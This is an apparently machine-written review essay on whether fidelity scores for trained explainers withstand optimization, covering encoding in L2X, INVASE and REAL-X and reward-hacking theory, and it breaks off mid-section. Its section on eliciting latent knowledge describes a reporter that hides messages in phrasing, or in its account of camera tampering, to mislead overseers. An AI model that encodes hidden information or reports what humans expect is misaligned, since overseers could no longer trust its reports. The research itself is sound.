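# Can any fidelity score withstand optimization by a trained explainer?

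## How explainers are trained against fidelity scores, and what encoding is

Modern machine-learning models compute their predictions from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from those numbers. Explanation methods try to supply the reasons. Some highlight the pixels, words or measurements that a prediction relied on, and others produce a few sentences of text. In one family of methods, developers train a second neural network, the explainer, to explain the first, the task model. People cannot grade explanations by the million, so developers use a fidelity score as the training target, an automatically computed measure of how well an explanation reflects what it explains.

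Such a score usually measures how well an evaluator, which is another model or procedure, can recover the task model's prediction from the explanation. Explainer and evaluator thus form a communication channel. Because the explainer has the whole input, it can compute the answer itself and send it in code through the form of the explanation, which raises the score without showing what drove the prediction. Researchers call this encoding. Some hold that enough optimization always produces it. Others rely on evaluators that never learn from the explainer, on proofs, on evaluators trained against an adversary, or on stopping training well short of the maximum score.

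### The training loop

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, set out the loop for explanations that select inputs. Take a patient's record $x$ with $D$ measurements, and a label $y$ such as a diagnosis. The explainer takes in $x$ and outputs a selection $s$, a row of $D$ ones and zeros with a one for each measurement to show. A masking function $m$ keeps those measurements and blanks the rest. The evaluator takes in the masked record and assigns a probability to every possible label. Training then adjusts the explainer to maximize

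$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big].$$

Here $q(y \mid m(x,s))$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of measurements shown, $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over patients and over the explainer's selections. Without the penalty, the explainer could show the whole record. With it, training favors explanations that convey the most about the label in the fewest inputs, which describes an efficient code as well as it describes a good explanation.

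Developers accept this risk to get faster explanations. Perturbation methods blank out part of an input, rerun the task model, record how the output changes, and repeat with another part. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, fit a small linear model around each input. Both approaches need many runs of the task model for one explanation. A trained explainer requires computation up front for training, but can then explain each input in one forward pass (a single run of the network).

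A trained explainer can save a lot of computing time. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for an image classifier on two common scores. Deletion measures how fast the classifier's probability for its chosen class falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion measures how fast it rises as they are added to a blank image. The explainer took 0.016 seconds per image, against 13.6 seconds for a method that searches for the best-scoring ranking of each image. It matched that method on insertion (0.611 for both) and did better on deletion (0.138 against 0.156, where lower is better). But each new task model needs a newly trained explainer. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would let the explainer exploit the classifier's weaknesses through fine-grained artifacts, so they ranked blocks of pixels, on grids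 whose size and position changed at random. They call both scores proxy measures.

### Forms of explanation and kinds of evaluator

A selection shows only part of the input, so the explainer controls which features appear but not their values. Attribution methods, which give every input feature an importance score, also produce selections when only the top few features are kept. Free-text explanations can include content that isn't in the input.

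Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the loop to text, using as explanations the chains of thought that a language model writes before its answer. They gave the task model each question twice, once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and once without. A second language model, the simulator, received the version with the cue, along with the task model's reasoning and answer, and predicted the task model's answer to the version without the cue. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction became a positive training example, and the rest became negative examples. The explainer and the task model are the same network.

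*Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts the same standard, known as simulatability, and illustrates it with a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Although this rule is a poor policy, it is an excellent explanation if accurate, because an auditor can use it to predict where the model will refuse too much or too little. Other researchers train explainers to put a task model's internal states into words.

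Evaluators differ in what they can learn from the explainer. A co-trained evaluator learns from the explainer's outputs while the explainer is also learning, so it can pick up any pattern that links the explainer's choices to the labels. L2X and INVASE, two selection methods from 2018 and 2019, work this way. A frozen evaluator is an existing model that developers use unchanged, such as the image classifier of Schinagl and colleagues or the simulator of Hase and Potts, which is prompted but not trained. The explainer can adapt to a frozen evaluator, which cannot adapt in return. Jethani and colleagues stress a further problem when the frozen evaluator is the task model itself. That model learned from complete inputs, so it is unclear what its output means when half the input is blanked out.

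One remedy is an independent evaluator, which developers never train on the explainer's choices. Instead, they train it on records in which a coin flip decides whether each measurement is hidden, so it learns to estimate what any subset of the values predicts.

### Explaining data and explaining a model

A score also depends on which label the evaluator has to recover. The label $y$ is the diagnosis that doctors confirmed if the goal is to understand a disease, and the classifier's output if the goal is to understand a classifier. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, treat this as a choice of the joint distribution $q(y,x)$ under which everything else is computed. To explain data, $q(y,x)$ is the population distribution. To explain a model with parameters $\theta$, the inputs still come from the population distribution $F(x)$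 but the labels come from the model, so $q(y,x) = F(x)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the make of the X-ray machine, because one hospital received the sicker patients. An explanation of the classifier should show the traces of the machine. If developers score an explainer on the doctors' diagnoses instead, it would learn to show the lungs, as an explanation of the disease should, and would hide the fault that an auditor is looking for. The choice of what to score against also affects encoding, because a selection that reveals the diagnosis may not reveal the classifier's output if the classifier ignores whatever the selection depends on.

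### The definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues introduce encoding with an imaginary explainer for telling bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The explainer has the patient's lab results, symptoms and vital signs. It shows the patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and hair color otherwise. Neither has any bearing on pneumonia, but an evaluator that has learned the rule recovers the diagnosis as accurately as one with the whole record, because which field appears indicates whether pneumonia is likely, whatever the field's value.

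To state this formally, write $e(x)$ for the selection that the explainer makes on input $x$, and $v$ for one particular selection, for instance "height only". Let $x_v$ be the inputs in that selection and $a$ the values they take, say 178 cm. The indicator $E_v$ equals 1 when $e(x)=v$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if there is a set of pairs $(v,a)$, occurring with more than zero probability, for which

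$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

The crossed-out $\perp$ means "is not independent of", and the bar means "given". So the label depends on whether this selection was made, even given the values shown.

Suppose three patients in ten have pneumonia and the full record settles the diagnosis. Among all patients who are 178 cm tall, the chance of pneumonia is 30 percent. Among those whose height the explainer showed, it is 100 percent. Height is the same in both groups, and only $E_v$ differs. Anyone who receives an explanation learns both that $x_v=a$ and that $e(x)=v$. Encoding is present when knowing $e(x)=v$ adds information about the label beyond what $x_v=a$ provides.

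The definition also covers cases in which every input shown is relevant. One test case from Puli and colleagues amounts to three fair coins. If the third coin lands heads, the label copies the first coin with probability 0.9; if it lands tails, the label copies the second coin with probability 0.9. An explainer that shows whichever coin the label copies is encoding, because its choice of coin gives information about the label beyond the value shown. Given only that the first coin is heads, the label is heads with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when the third coin is heads and 0.5 when it is tails. Given also that the explainer picked the first coin, the probability is 0.9. The third coin is a control-flow input, one that determines which other inputs matter, and the explanation depends on it without showing it.

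Jethani and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. When a patient has chest pain, cardiac imaging is the test to look at if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if the level is normal. An explanation that shows only the image omits the troponin level that made the image relevant.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs exactly when two conditions hold together: the values shown do not already determine that the explainer would make this selection, and the selection carries information about the label beyond those values. An explainer can therefore avoid encoding by also showing the values that determine its selection. For example, if it shows the troponin level beside the image, and its choice of image depends on nothing else, the selection adds no information about the label beyond the values shown. Without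 encoding, everything an evaluator learns about the label from an explanation comes from values that a reader can inspect.

### Error and persuasion

An explainer that shows hair color for every patient does not encode, because $E_v$ never varies. Its explanations are useless, and they will usually get a low recovery score. Errors of this sort are common in trained explainers. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) presents a method that detects low-quality explanations from trained explainers and improves them with extra computation. Error normally lowers the score and encoding raises it, so optimizing the score discourages error but encourages encoding.

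An explanation's score also depends on the evaluator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on language models trained to explain their own behavior, with five simulators of varying strength as evaluators. The trained explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's answer, and these claims were often wrong. The explanations misled the strong simulators but improved the weak ones' predictions.

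Persuasion is separate from encoding because it concerns the effect on people. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding explanations through a simulator of human decisions. The simulator, a set of small networks, predicted individual decisions with 71.0 percent accuracy, where the ceiling for any model with the same information was 72.9 percent. Such a reward tracks how people respond, so it would be no lower if the explanation misdescribed the task model. Encoding does not require a human audience. The evaluator would score a pneumonia patient's height highly as an explanation even though a doctor would find it baffling.

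### Disagreement among fidelity scores

So far fidelity has figured as one quantity that a score measures well or badly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that it is not. They compare three established criteria. Infidelity is the squared gap between the changes in the model's output that an attribution predicts and the changes that occur. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the selected inputs remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected inputs go. Their worked case has a model with four inputs and an output of 20, and the two highest-valued inputs count as selected:

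| Values given to inputs 1–4 | Selected inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation means. Selecting a set of inputs may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and these two claims need different tests.

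*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that a single attribution rule is optimal on six faithfulness metrics at once, but only as the paper re-formalizes them. The proof cannot extend to every pair of criteria in their original form, because in the four-input case the only explanation with zero infidelity is 12, 3, 2, 1, and it has the worst sufficiency in the table. Training an explainer on one score therefore leads to different explanations than training it on another, and a finding that one score resists encoding does not carry over to other scores.

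### What it would mean for a score to resist

A score can withstand optimization in three senses, which differ in strength. The first is that no explanation with the highest possible score encodes, which Puli and colleagues call weak detection. This is little help if the explainer cannot reach the optimum, for instance because it is allowed to show only one input. The second is that every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one, which they call strong detection. This is a severe demand, since even the useless explainer that always shows hair color must then outscore the one that switches between hair color and height. The third is that high-scoring encoding explanations exist, but the explainer does not arrive at them in the training actually done, given its starting point, constraints and number of training steps. Mathematics can settle whether a score, as defined, meets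 the first two, but the third is mostly a matter for experiment.

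## The case that optimization always leads to encoding

Mathematical proofs have largely settled the question for scores that use a co-trained evaluator. Under mild conditions, the best-scoring explanations encode, so these scores fail weak detection. The argument relies mostly on counting. An explanation that varies with the input carries information in its form, and an evaluator that sees many explanations alongside the correct labels can learn to read that information. Pressure for short explanations then favors the shortest code, even if the inputs shown are unrelated to the label. The view that optimization always leads to encoding extends this reasoning to all scores, but with weaker support.

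### How much a selection can carry

A selection from $D$ inputs can take $2^D$ different forms, so it can carry up to $D$ bits. If the explainer may show at most $n$ inputs, the capacity falls to

$$\log_2 \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{D}{i} \text{ bits,}$$

where $\binom{D}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ inputs out of $D$.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this limit does little to restrain an explainer. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so an explainer that shows exactly one pixel can convey up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits through its choice. Naming one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. The explainer could reserve 78 pixels to signal each digit and still choose, within each group, the pixel that looks most plausible on the image at hand. With two pixels, it has 306,936 pairs to choose from, or about 18.2 bits.

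The evaluator can read such a code only if it can tell which pixel the explainer chose. Some masking functions replace every hidden value with a marker that never occurs in real data, so the evaluator sees the whole row of ones and zeros. Others multiply hidden values by zero. If the images also store their background as zero, a hidden pixel looks the same as a background pixel, and the code has to use pixels on the pen stroke. That leaves fewer pixels to choose from, but choosing one of 100 would still carry 6.6 bits, twice what the code needs.

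### L2X and INVASE

Jethani and colleagues show that the two best-known methods with co-trained evaluators, L2X and INVASE, both maximize the objective given earlier, $\mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)]$, over the parameters of both the explainer and the evaluator. An improvement counts the same under this objective whether it comes from the explainer showing better inputs or from the explainer and evaluator learning a shared code.

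INVASE gives each input its own probability of being shown and samples each one independently. Its penalty $R(s)$ is the number of inputs shown. It also trains a third network on complete inputs and subtracts that network's log-probability from the score. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the selection, so it makes training less noisy without changing the best solution. L2X uses a fixed limit $k$ instead of a penalty. It draws $k$ times from the explainer's distribution over inputs and shows the inputs drawn.

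*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X and used information theory to interpret it as finding the inputs that carry the most information about the task model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation holds only under certain conditions. One is that the evaluator's output equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given only the values of the selected inputs $S$. Co-training an evaluator with the explainer does not push it toward this probability, because it learns from inputs that this particular explainer selected. Its best estimate is instead the probability of the label given both the values and the fact that the explainer selected those inputs. The difference between these two probabilities defines encoding.

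### What the best-scoring explainer does

Jethani and colleagues prove what the maximum of the objective looks like in two situations. Their first lemma concerns labels without noise. It assumes that

- the label $y$ is a deterministic function of the input $x$;
- there are no more classes than inputs, $K \le D$;
- the penalty $R$ grows with every additional input shown;
- the masking function lets the evaluator see which inputs are hidden.

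Then, at the optimum, the explainer shows at most one input for any example.

The proof uses the count above. To predict perfectly, the evaluator must receive at least $\log_2 K$ bits. The choice of at most $J$ inputs can carry these bits if and only if $\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{D}{i} \ge K$, and since $D \ge K$, one input is enough. An explainer can therefore work out the class itself and signal it by selecting at most one input, and an evaluator can look up the class from that selection. This pair predicts as well as any pair can. Selecting more inputs increases the penalty without improving the prediction. The proof does not use the values of the selected inputs.

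The penalty can make a code score better than a short and truthful explanation. Suppose the label simply copies the first input, a fair coin. Showing that coin every time is the ideal explanation. The evaluator is then always right, so $\log q = 0$, and with the number of inputs shown as the penalty, the objective is $-\lambda$. Now suppose the explainer shows the coin when it lands heads and shows nothing when it lands tails. The evaluator is still always right, because an empty explanation signals tails, but the explainer incurs the penalty only half the time, so the objective improves to $-\lambda/2$. (If $\lambda$ is large enough, never showing anything scores better still.) L2X avoids this version of the problem because it draws a fixed number of times and has no penalty for inputs shown, so with $k=1$ the truthful explainer in this example ties for the best score.

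Real labels are noisy, and a good evaluator should report probabilities, not only classes. A further lemma covers this case by treating each selection as an index into a table of probability vectors that the evaluator has memorized. The explainer needs only enough distinct selections to cover the table. For example, if a patient's record has 100 measurements and a yes-or-no diagnosis, there are 101 ways to show at most one measurement, counting the empty selection, which is enough to assign one to each whole percentage from 0 to 100. The explainer could therefore report the patient's risk to the nearest percent while showing at most one measurement, even an irrelevant one. This lemma shows only that such an explainer and evaluator exist, whereas the lemma about noise-free labels describes every optimum.

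The remaining lemma concerns control-flow inputs. Suppose a decision tree produces the label. The control-flow inputs determine which leaf an example reaches, and each leaf predicts the label from its own set of inputs. If no two leaves use the same set and the penalty again grows with every input shown, the preferred maximum of the objective leaves out inputs used only for branching.

For the proof, Jethani and colleagues compare two explainers. One shows every input on the path through the tree, including those at the leaf, and the other shows only the inputs at the leaf. Each leaf has its own set of inputs, so the selection identifies the leaf and the evaluator predicts equally well in both cases. The leaf-only explainer therefore scores higher whenever the path to some leaf includes a branching input that the leaf doesn't use, because it avoids the penalty for showing that input. In the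 earlier example of chest pain, an evaluator that receives a cardiac image instead of a chest X-ray can infer that the troponin level was abnormal, so showing the level adds a penalty of $\lambda$ without improving the prediction. The comparison rules out the complete explanation as an optimum, but it doesn't establish that the leaf-only one is optimal. The table-lookup argument suggests that a flexible explainer could compress further.

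The leaves must use different inputs, because if two leaves used the same set, the selection would no longer reveal which leaf applied, and there would be some benefit to showing the branching input. L2X has no growing penalty, but it also omits the branching input when its limit $k$ is just large enough for the leaf's inputs.

### What trained explainers did

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X and INVASE on MNIST and on synthetic data, along with BASE-X, a control they built to keep differences in the optimization procedure from confounding the comparison with their own method. They measured each trained explainer's accuracy twice, once with the evaluator trained alongside it and once with an independent evaluator. On MNIST, they kept the setting for each method that showed the fewest pixels while its accuracy stayed within five percent of the 97.8 percent reached by a model that sees whole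 images. For L2X, that setting showed one pixel.

Each of the three synthetic data sets had eleven random inputs. Ten fed the functions that produced the label, and the sign of the eleventh decided which function applied. The eleventh input mattered in every case, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the explainer showed it.

| Method | MNIST accuracy, co-trained evaluator | MNIST accuracy, independent evaluator | Control-flow input shown, three synthetic data sets |
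|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% |

The L2X result on digits is about as clear as evidence of encoding can be. Random guessing among ten digits gives about 10 percent, so the single pixels were almost useless to an evaluator that didn't know the code. A truthful one-pixel explanation would also do badly with this evaluator, because one pixel cannot identify a digit. The 96.0 percent accuracy is the sign of encoding, because it cannot have come from the pixel's value.

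The drop for INVASE is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE seemed to optimize poorly with so many inputs and showed much the same pixels whatever the digit. BASE-X came closer to what the mathematics predicts, signaling the digits 1 and 7 by showing a few pixels or none. On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones and the two classes were about equal in size, L2X fell from 75.0 to 54.0 percent.

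The synthetic results only partly fit the lemma on control-flow inputs. The lemma predicts that the switching input will never be shown, but every method showed it at least some of the time. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimization for INVASE. For L2X, the cause is a limit $k$ that was higher than necessary. On the third data set, both functions use four inputs and the best setting was $k=5$, so L2X always had a free slot, and it showed the switching input most often on that data set.

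These omissions barely affected the score. On the first synthetic data set, INVASE reached 71.3 percent accuracy with its own evaluator. An explainer trained with an independent evaluator reached 70.1 percent and showed the switching input every time. A developer who compared only those two scores would have picked INVASE, which left out this essential input more than half the time. Switching data had been a benchmark from the start. *Learning to Explain* tested L2X on a data set whose important inputs depend roughly on the sign of one of them, and reported that L2X outperformed all the other methods on it.

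The networks in these 2021 experiments were tiny by today's standards. For the digits, an explainer with three hidden layers of 200 units could still recognize the digit and signal it.

### Evaluators that do not train with the explainer

An evaluator can still learn the explainer's code when the two networks are trained one after the other. ROAR, an evaluation procedure from 2019, trains a new model on the masked inputs after the explanations are finished. Jethani and colleagues note that this model can learn the code just as a co-trained evaluator does, since it is trained on the same explanations paired with the same labels. A frozen evaluator cannot learn a code, but the explainer may still learn to exploit its errors.

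Is there a general reason to expect that it will? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem that appears to supply one. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy gives the probability of each action in each state and a reward function scores the results. The proxy is the reward that training uses, and the true reward is what the developers want. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average amount of each that policy $\pi$ collects. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

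$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a move which improves the proxy makes the true result worse. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

This applies to explanations if the input is the state, the explanation is the action, the explainer is the policy and the fidelity score is the proxy. Suppose an input has a complete, a partial and a misleading explanation, with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0 and scores of 1, 0 and 0. The score never ranks a worse explanation above a better one. An explainer that always gives the partial explanation averages a quality of 1 and a score of 0. An explainer that gives the complete explanation 10% of the time and the misleading one 90% of the time averages a quality of 0.2 and a score of 0.1. Training on the score would favor the second explainer, even though its average quality is lower. Only a score that puts the partial explanation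 exactly halfway between the other two avoids every reversal of this kind, and such a score is the true quality on a different scale.

The theorem generalizes this. On the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair of rewards is either equivalent, meaning both rank all policies in the same order, or trivial, meaning one gives every policy the same value. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid this, because the result also holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the best score. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies.

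The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The average reward is then linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the averages in the example relied on this linearity. The proof also requires an open set of policies, roughly one in which every action probability can shift a little independently of the others.

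Not all explainers meet these assumptions. Digital images and texts of limited length are finite in number. The theorem also requires that an explanation's score depend only on the input and the explanation, which is true when the evaluator is frozen. If the evaluator is co-trained, the score also depends on everything else the explainer does, so the theorem doesn't apply, though the lemmas of Jethani and colleagues cover much of this case.

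Openness is more doubtful. A network with a million parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible images, so it cannot adjust its behavior on each image separately, and the explainers it can represent do not form an open set. For infinite sets that contain no open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example that admits an unhackable pair and another that doesn't, and they leave the general case unresolved. For finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies, they prove the opposite of the main theorem: every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. However, a developer who cannot write down the true reward cannot use the proof to identify that proxy.

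The main problem is the theorem's target. The theorem compares a score with a target reward that grades explanations one at a time, but encoding is not a property of one explanation. In the earlier pneumonia example, showing a patient's height would not be encoding if the explainer showed height for everyone. A reward computed from a single input and a single explanation cannot distinguish that case from the one where height is a code. So the theorem applies to targets such as "this selection lists the inputs that the model used here", and it does not prove that optimizing a score leads to encoding.

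Even where the theorem applies, it establishes that a harmful move exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversals in their rankings involve elaborate behavior that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, since in effect it accepts only a rescaled copy of the true reward. Experience up to 2022 was also mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite a study from that year by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem does undercut the assurance that a score is safe to maximize because it agrees with good judgment on every explanation anyone has compared.

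### Answers written for another model

A text explanation can take far more forms than a selection of pixels, and the worry about hidden codes in text predates most work on training models to explain themselves. That worry grew out of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as intended. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. A reporter attached to the predictor reads its internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

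People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters fit those cases equally well. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor's state represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief has made the video look normal, only the direct translator reports the theft.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one popular family, which rewards the reporter for how much its answers help an auxiliary model with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations. The human simulator gives the same answers whether or not the camera has been fooled, so its answers should help less than the direct translator's. In this arrangement, the reporter is an explainer, the auxiliary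 model is a co-trained evaluator, and the reward is a fidelity score.

The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter can pass large amounts of information to the auxiliary model by varying the phrasing and syntax of an answer without changing its meaning. An answer with ten places where either of two wordings would do can carry ten bits, slightly more than it takes to identify one pixel among 784. The reporter can also use questions whose answers people cannot check. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" 99 times in 100, a truthful answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average, while an answer chosen to suit a code can convey a full bit. Unless the truth is as unpredictable as a coin flip, the code can carry more information than truthful answers can, and a reward for usefulness favors the code. The center considered such channels essentially always available and gave only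 an honorable mention to proposals that these channels defeated.

Better proposals either stripped the wording of everything but its meaning or limited the number of possible answers, and they also required the answers to be consistent with one another. The center replied that a reporter might still hide a message in its choice of account. Where observation leaves facts open, many consistent accounts of the world fit the video, and the reporter could pick the one that carries the most information. One open fact is whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might answer even that question to suit its hidden message. The center conceded that there may be no tractable way to hide messages like this. It treated the possibility that there is one as a further pessimistic assumption, and it paid prizes to proposals that only this objection could defeat.

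The objection comes from a research method that Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. One plausible case is enough to reject a strategy, regardless of how likely it is. The objection therefore shows how text can encode information, but it includes no experiment or estimate of how often training would lead to this.

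### What the argument assumes

The argument requires enough capacity in both networks and in the channel between them. An explainer that cannot work out the task model's output cannot encode it. A small network was enough for digits, and developers who want good explanations of a capable model have reasons to use a capable explainer. Shrinking the channel offers little protection, because a yes-or-no label takes only one bit, and an explanation can carry one bit unless it never varies.

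Encoding also requires enough training. The lemmas describe the maximum of the objective, and the control-flow rates in the table indicate that actual explainers stop short of it. Jethani and colleagues observe that a developer could use an independent evaluator to choose the best of several co-trained explainers, but that this would work only to the extent that optimization had failed. Better training methods would make the problem worse. Good behavior early in training is weak evidence of good behavior later. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

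The last assumption is that the score differs from what it is supposed to measure. For L2X and INVASE, the difference arises because the evaluator learns what the explainer's choices indicate about the label. An evaluator that output the exact probability of the label given only the values shown would not reward the explainer for encoding the label in a pixel's position.

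## The case for evaluators trained independently of the explainer

An evaluator cannot read a code that it had no chance to learn. So in 2021 Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator that is trained without the explainer, and Puli and colleagues later proved that the explanations that score best under it do not encode. The proof assumes that the explainer can show any number of inputs. If explanations have to be short, encoding can raise the score again, because the explainer can choose which inputs to show in each case so that the evaluator's prediction is right more often than the shown values justify. Puli and colleagues added a penalty that reduces this advantage, but no fixed penalty rules out encoding in every case.

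### EVAL-X

EVAL-X is the independent evaluator from the earlier tests of L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. It learns from records in which each input has an even chance of being hidden, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big],$$

where the random mask $r$ takes the place of the explainer's selection $s$. Once training ends, developers freeze the evaluator and use it to score an explainer's selections.

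Jethani and colleagues prove that the ideal evaluator outputs the true probability of the label given the values of whichever inputs it is shown. Because $r$ is independent of both the record and the label, the pattern of hidden inputs carries no information about the label. The objective therefore splits into $2^D$ equally weighted terms, one for each subset of inputs, and each term is highest when the evaluator outputs the true probability for that subset. An evaluator flexible enough to fit each subset separately maximizes all the terms at once.

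In the earlier pneumonia example, the explainer shows height for patients who are likely to have pneumonia and hair color for the others. An EVAL-X evaluator is trained on randomly selected features, so its training examples include each of these features alone for both sick and healthy patients. It learns that neither feature has any bearing on pneumonia and predicts the base rate of 30 percent when shown either one. The explainer's choice of feature still encodes who is likely to have pneumonia, but its explanations score no better than showing nothing.

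### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues then trained an explainer, REAL-X, against an evaluator of this kind. Each training step updates the evaluator on a randomly masked copy of the records, and updates only the explainer on a second copy of the same records, which the explainer has masked. As in INVASE, the explainer incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each input it shows. Training the evaluator fully before the explainer worked about equally well.

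On MNIST, REAL-X reached 93.8 percent accuracy with its own evaluator and 86.7 percent with a separately trained EVAL-X evaluator. The next best method under EVAL-X, BASE-X, reached 56.9 percent. Both evaluators that scored REAL-X learned from random masks, so the seven-point gap probably reflects errors specific to the evaluator that the explainer trained against.

On the three synthetic data sets, REAL-X always selected the control-flow input, while the methods with co-trained evaluators often left it out. REAL-X selected between 93.5 and 98.4 percent of the important inputs. However, up to 10.7 percent of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1 percent for INVASE.

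Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to compare four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some showing enlarged hearts. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the explanations in random order and ranked them by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

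This is good evidence against codes that use irrelevant pixels, which would have confused a radiologist, but weaker evidence against encoding in general. An explanation can show medically sensible pixels and still hide why the explainer chose them for this patient, and the radiologists had no way to notice.

### Weak and strong detection

Comparing scores in general requires formal versions of the two properties introduced earlier. Write $\text{score}(e)$ for the score of an explainer $e$. A score has weak detection if

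$$\text{score}(e^*) = \max_e \text{score}(e) \;\Rightarrow\; e^* \text{ does not encode.}$$

It has strong detection if

$$\text{score}(e') > \text{score}(e) \quad \text{for every encoding } e \text{ and every non-encoding } e'.$$

Strong detection implies weak detection. An explainer that always shows the whole input never encodes. Under strong detection it therefore scores above every encoder, so no encoder can have the highest score.

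Two older evaluation procedures, ROAR and FRESH, fail both tests. In the versions Puli and colleagues analyze, each removes the inputs that the explanation shows and trains a new model to predict the label from the rest. ROAR masks the removed inputs and FRESH deletes them. The worse the new model predicts, the better the explanation scores, on the assumption that removing a good explanation leaves nothing useful for predicting the label.

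The earlier example with three fair coins shows the flaw. Call the coins $a$, $b$ and $c$, and count heads as 1. With probability 0.9, the label $y$ copies $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$. The encoding explainer shows $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, but never shows $c$. Suppose $c=1$. Removing $a$ leaves $b$, which has no influence on the label, and $c$, which by itself doesn't make either label more likely. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged when $c=0$. The remaining coins therefore don't help predict the label, and the encoding explainer gets the highest possible score.

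Training the new model on the coin shown, instead of the coins left out, doesn't help, because the model can then learn the code and the encoder again ties for first place.

### EVAL-X on the three coins

Puli and colleagues use the same coins to show what EVAL-X can and cannot detect. The EVAL-X score is the average log-probability that the ideal evaluator gives to the correct label. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A score of 0 means the evaluator always gives the correct label a probability of 1.

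The best explanation shows $c$ together with the coin that the label copies. The evaluator then knows which coin matters and gives probability 0.9 to that coin's value. It is right 90 percent of the time, so the score is

$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx -0.325.$$

This explanation does not encode, since anyone who sees $c$ can work out which other coin the explainer would show.

The encoding explainer shows only the coin that the label copies. Suppose the evaluator receives $a=1$ and nothing else. It has learned from random masks, so it gives heads the probability of 0.7 calculated earlier for a reader who doesn't know $c$. But this explainer shows $a$ only when $c=1$, and then the label matches $a$ 90 percent of the time. The score is

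$$0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 \approx -0.441.$$

An explainer that always shows $a$ gets the same probability of 0.7 from the evaluator, but its coin matches the label only 70 percent of the time, so its score is $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx -0.611$. If an explainer always shows $c$, the evaluator assigns even odds and the score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.693$.

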